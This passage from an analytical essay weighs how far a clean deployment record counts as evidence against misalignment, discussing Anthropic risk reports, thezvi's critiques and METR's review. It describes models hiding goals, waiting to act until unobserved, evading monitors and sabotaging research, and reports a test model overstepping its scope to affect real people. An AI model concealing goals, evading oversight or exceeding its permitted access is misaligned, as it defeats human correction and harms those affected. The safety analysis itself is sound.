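With three expected incidents, as at the zero-failure bound, the ratio is about 1/20, so the odds that the model has the disposition fall by a factor of about 20. With ten expected incidents, they fall by a factor of 22,000, and with a tenth of an expected incident, by only 10%.

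Ten million clean sessions can therefore be overwhelming evidence against one disposition and almost no evidence against another.

### Dispositions that leave the record clean anyway

Suppose an assessor of the example record considers three possibilities. The agent may have no bad disposition. It may have an overt one, which would cause a failure once in a million sessions, and the developer would notice every failure. Or it may have a quiet one, which would leave the record clean because the agent would act on it only in conditions that haven't arisen or when nobody was likely to catch it.

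| Possibility | Before the record | After 10 million clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No bad disposition | 90% | 94.7% |
| Overt disposition | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Quiet disposition | 5% | 5.3% |

The record reduces the probability of the overt disposition to almost zero. The quiet one becomes slightly more likely, because the three probabilities have to add up to 100%. The total chance of a bad disposition falls from 10% to 5.3%. It is already down to 5.5% after 3 million sessions, and it would still be 5.3% after a billion.

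The record also can't settle a disagreement about quiet dispositions. If one assessor initially gives them a probability of 0.5% and another gives them 20%, and both give the overt disposition 5%, then after seeing the record they will put quiet dispositions at about 0.5% and 21%.

A disposition can stay unseen without any deception by the model if the situation that triggers it never arises, as with the agent that would wipe a stranger's backups but never came across any. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a milder tendency that also depended on the situation. Early tests of Claude Opus 4 with simulated users who had serious delusions were mostly encouraging, because the model challenged the delusions with some tact. A larger investigation after release found that the model became less reliable in long conversations where the user kept insisting.

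The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 put the model in a much rarer situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

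Suppose similar conditions arose in one of the example record's 10 million sessions, and the agent had the same tendency to overstep. The record would still have about a 79% chance of being clean, so a clean record would lower the odds of that tendency by only about a fifth. A few dozen runs under the right conditions were enough to reveal the tendency.

### What the example record tests

The same calculation gives very different results for different dispositions:

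| What the agent is disposed to do | Expected incidents | Effect of the clean record on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Delete carelessly, once in 100,000 sessions, with half the cases noticed | 50 | Practically ruled out |
| Delete carelessly, once in a million sessions, with a fifth noticed | 2 | About 7 times lower |
| Overstep in a fifth of sessions of a kind that arises once in 10 million | 0.2 at most | At most 1.25 times lower |
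| Act only when nobody would notice | 0 | None |
| Act only after gaining permissions it has never had | 0 | None |

The top row is worth ruling out. In the command-line coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents damaged systems outside the project about once in 245 sessions. An agent with that rate would have done so about 41,000 times in the example record, and a developer would be very unlikely to miss them all. Careless agents like this may well cause more trouble in practice than scheming ones.

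A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent, careless and visible misbehaviour, but the last two rows require evidence from other sources.

### Anthropic's argument from experience

Anthropic has used the clean records of its earlier models in a series of risk reports, mainly about sabotage, such as a model tampering with safety research or planting flaws in important code. The company is mainly concerned about what it calls a coherent misaligned goal, a harmful aim that a model pursues across many kinds of interaction. Such a goal would give a model many chances to reveal itself, which raises r in the example. But Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, says that such a model would also take opportunities to stop people discovering its goal, which lowers d. Whether a clean record is reassuring depends on which effect is larger.

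The 2025 pilot report used deployment experience mostly to check Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4. The model might have behaved well in those tests only because it recognised them, or the tests might have missed an important kind of misbehaviour. If either were true, Anthropic would expect the model to do surprising things after release, especially when the stakes were high. It had seen no clear change in behaviour like this when it released similarly capable models. A footnote made an exception for models with dangerous goals that didn't think the right moment to act had come, but Anthropic thought this would take "implausibly strong situational awareness" and complex reasoning.

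The Opus 4.6 report put more weight on how much earlier models had been used. Anthropic said it had deployed them so widely, sometimes in fairly high-stakes work, that a coherent misaligned goal would probably have produced warning signs. Anthropic had seen none, so it concluded that its training process tends not to produce such goals and that the next similar model was unlikely to have one.

It also warned that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument requires an earlier model with similar training that isn't dramatically less capable. People must also have looked hard for warning signs in that model without finding any. Even then, someone could have corrupted the new model's training data.

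The report then described a model that decides it "cannot afford to risk getting caught". Such a model might do nothing harmful, or only things that would go unnoticed for many months after release. Anthropic said the absence of bad behaviour would then not be enough evidence that the model was safe. It considered this scenario very unlikely for models up to the current level of capability, because it expected that some failure along the way would have given a warning.

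By April 2026, in the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began the argument by saying that earlier models "lack the covert capabilities" to hide coherent misaligned goals reliably over a high volume of use. Previously, it had begun with how widely people had used the models. The new version states more openly the assumption that models with hidden goals would sometimes have slipped. Without that assumption, heavy use is not reassuring about such goals.

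Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before, because the model was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases. The company again described a model that won't risk getting caught, but its reassurance covered only models up to Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it also relied on direct tests of abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without showing it.

The August 2026 risk report made the assumption the first of eight numbered claims: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Experience with earlier models now supports a later claim, that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is unlikely in the newest models. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts in the report that many of the other claims would fail if the first one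 were false.

### How much the assumption contributes

In the example, suppose the 5% for a quiet disposition refers entirely to a hidden goal. If the agent couldn't hide it reliably, it would slip once in a million sessions and the developer would notice. That would mean ten expected incidents, so a goal that the agent was bad at hiding would be no more credible after the record than an overt disposition. What remains is the chance that it had such a goal and could hide it:

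| Confidence that an agent with a hidden goal would slip | Chance of a hidden goal after the clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.06% |

This example supports Anthropic's argument reasonably well. An agent would have to be extraordinarily reliable to hide a goal across 10 million sessions. If it would noticeably slip even once every 3.3 million sessions on average, a clean record of that length would cut the odds that it has a hidden goal by a factor of about 20. A long record is much stronger evidence when there is also good evidence that the agent is bad at hiding things.

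However, the first column is about an agent with a hidden goal, so evidence that ordinary agents make obvious mistakes is relevant only if that agent would make them too. The table also leaves out agents that haven't misbehaved only because the situation that would trigger it has never come up, and these agents don't need to be good at hiding anything.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes coherent goals from *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and doesn't pursue or hide it elsewhere. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic called its case that the model lacked this kind of misalignment "somewhat weaker" and said it depended more on which situations the tests happened to cover. The Mythos Preview update argued that such misalignment was unlikely to be strategic or covert. Anthropic mainly worried that the situation that triggered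 it might also happen to be a good opportunity to do damage, which it expected to be rare but possible.

thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, and thinks it might even be worse. The context could be that the model is confident it isn't in a test, or that it has a lot to gain by acting. A goal that appears only in those conditions would be narrow by Anthropic's definition but would appear exactly when it could do most harm. It would also be absent from ordinary use without the model having to hide anything.

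### Evidence that models would slip

The pilot report gives the most detailed evidence that Opus 4 was bad at hiding things. Anthropic ran three kinds of test:

- In one, the model had to complete an innocent task and a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. It did poorly. When it could reason in writing first, it was unable to avoid mentioning the side task.
- In another, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. Its work was generally either sabotaged so obviously that a weaker model could often catch it, or good enough not to count as sabotage.
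- In the third, it had to decide when to misbehave under patchy monitoring. It did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use, but was "somewhat competent" when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different.

Opus 4 also made obvious mistakes in ordinary work, including errors in two- and three-digit arithmetic. A model that unreliable would probably bungle a complicated secret plan often enough for someone to notice. But Anthropic wasn't highly confident that its tests had brought out the model's full ability, and said that better prompting might noticeably improve the results.

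Further evidence comes from models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Models taught to lie about certain information usually admitted it when pressed. In another study, the researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent hidden objective, and still needed intensive extra training to stop it from readily confessing. Anthropic took this as some evidence that a small training mistake is unlikely to produce a well-hidden goal. Most of these experiments used models less capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic said in April that this significantly limited its confidence that the findings would hold for Mythos Preview.

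All of this evidence could be circular, because a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that ability from its testers. Anthropic's answer for Opus 4 was that its unreliability fitted a gradual trend among earlier models. For the unreliability to be faked, models would have had to change quickly from being genuinely unreliable to being reliable and good at faking unreliability. They would also have had to keep faking it despite a large effort to train them to perform well.

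This seems a good answer when each model is only a little better than the last. It also explains why Anthropic expects some warning before a model learns to wait silently. If the same training produced the same bad goal in several generations, the earlier, clumsier models would have tried something and failed. But there would be no earlier failures to learn from if the goal first appeared in a model that was already good at hiding it.

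### Does waiting take much skill?

A model that does its job while waiting for a better opportunity has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one that attempts a complicated crime, because it has done nothing wrong yet that it needs to disguise. This makes Anthropic's view that waiting requires strong situational awareness and complex reasoning important, since the tests of covert sabotage mostly examine models that act.

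thezvi compares such models to people. When a failed attempt would be irreversible, or would permanently change how others see them, people often do nothing until they are cornered or about to lose the chance. General fear and doubt keep most people from doing unusual things, often without any worked-out plan. On this view, a model might hold back without the sophisticated reasoning that Anthropic has in mind.

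thezvi expects a tipping point as models improve. A weak model may try something hopeless because it doesn't understand that it will fail. A more capable one may see the danger and hold back. Later models may start to act when they judge that they can succeed, perhaps well after they first became able to.

If thezvi is right, a clean record could become less informative as models get better. It is strong evidence that a reckless, clumsy model had no dangerous goal, because such a model would probably have tried to act on one, but it is weaker evidence about a cautious model, which might wait. Anthropic could reply that a model still has to reason about whether to wait, and that its written reasoning or internal workings might reveal this. Anthropic says limited studies of recent models' internals have reassured it further, but the more it relies on those studies, the less its reassurance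 depends on the clean record.

thezvi agrees that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, despite being sceptical of much of the evidence, and thinks people would probably know by now about misalignment that appeared across many kinds of situation. The objection is to relying so heavily on tests, because a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise when it was being tested.

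### METR's review

METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to an unredacted version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

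So the independent reviewer also relied partly on a clean record. Weeks of incident-free use by many people are good evidence against careless, visible failures. They also slightly support the assumption about hiding, because a model that is unexpectedly good at deception might have other unexpected abilities, and thousands of curious users might have found some of them.

Public use is less informative about sabotage inside an AI company, one of the report's main concerns. Few members of the public ask a model to review the code used to train its successor. A model disposed to commit sabotage only when it had access to such code would have caused no incidents in those weeks.

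### Why the risk rating rose in August

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the full assessment. Two months later, the company raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

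According to thezvi, the August report said its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but gave "low" out of caution because uncertainty had increased. It also separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so, as thezvi points out, the overall rating could hardly have been lower anyway.

Anthropic blamed the incidents on failures of operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards, and people could see what the models had done once they looked at the transcripts. The incidents weren't evidence that a model was patiently pursuing a hidden goal.

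But they did weaken the argument from silence, because even a model that is bad at hiding things produces a warning sign only if somebody looks, and Anthropic's routine checks had missed the incidents in its own tests. thezvi asked "are you sure you would notice?" in response to the claim that the company would have seen signs of serious misalignment.

Such doubt also limits the likelihood ratio. If the assessor of the example record thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitoring can't recognise the overt disposition's failures, no clean record can lower the odds of that disposition by more than a factor of ten. Its probability would start at 5% and fall no lower than about 0.5%, and the total probability of a bad disposition would stay near 5.8%.

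Anthropic argues that repeated attempts would expose a misaligned model. This addresses part of the doubt, but it doesn't help with a model that makes no attempts until it is ready.

thezvi would be inclined to rate the risk "medium", and came away from the August report slightly less confident that it was low, having expected the best available arguments to be stronger. But thezvi also notes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", which makes the disagreement hard to settle. In the pilot report, Anthropic said it didn't understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability.
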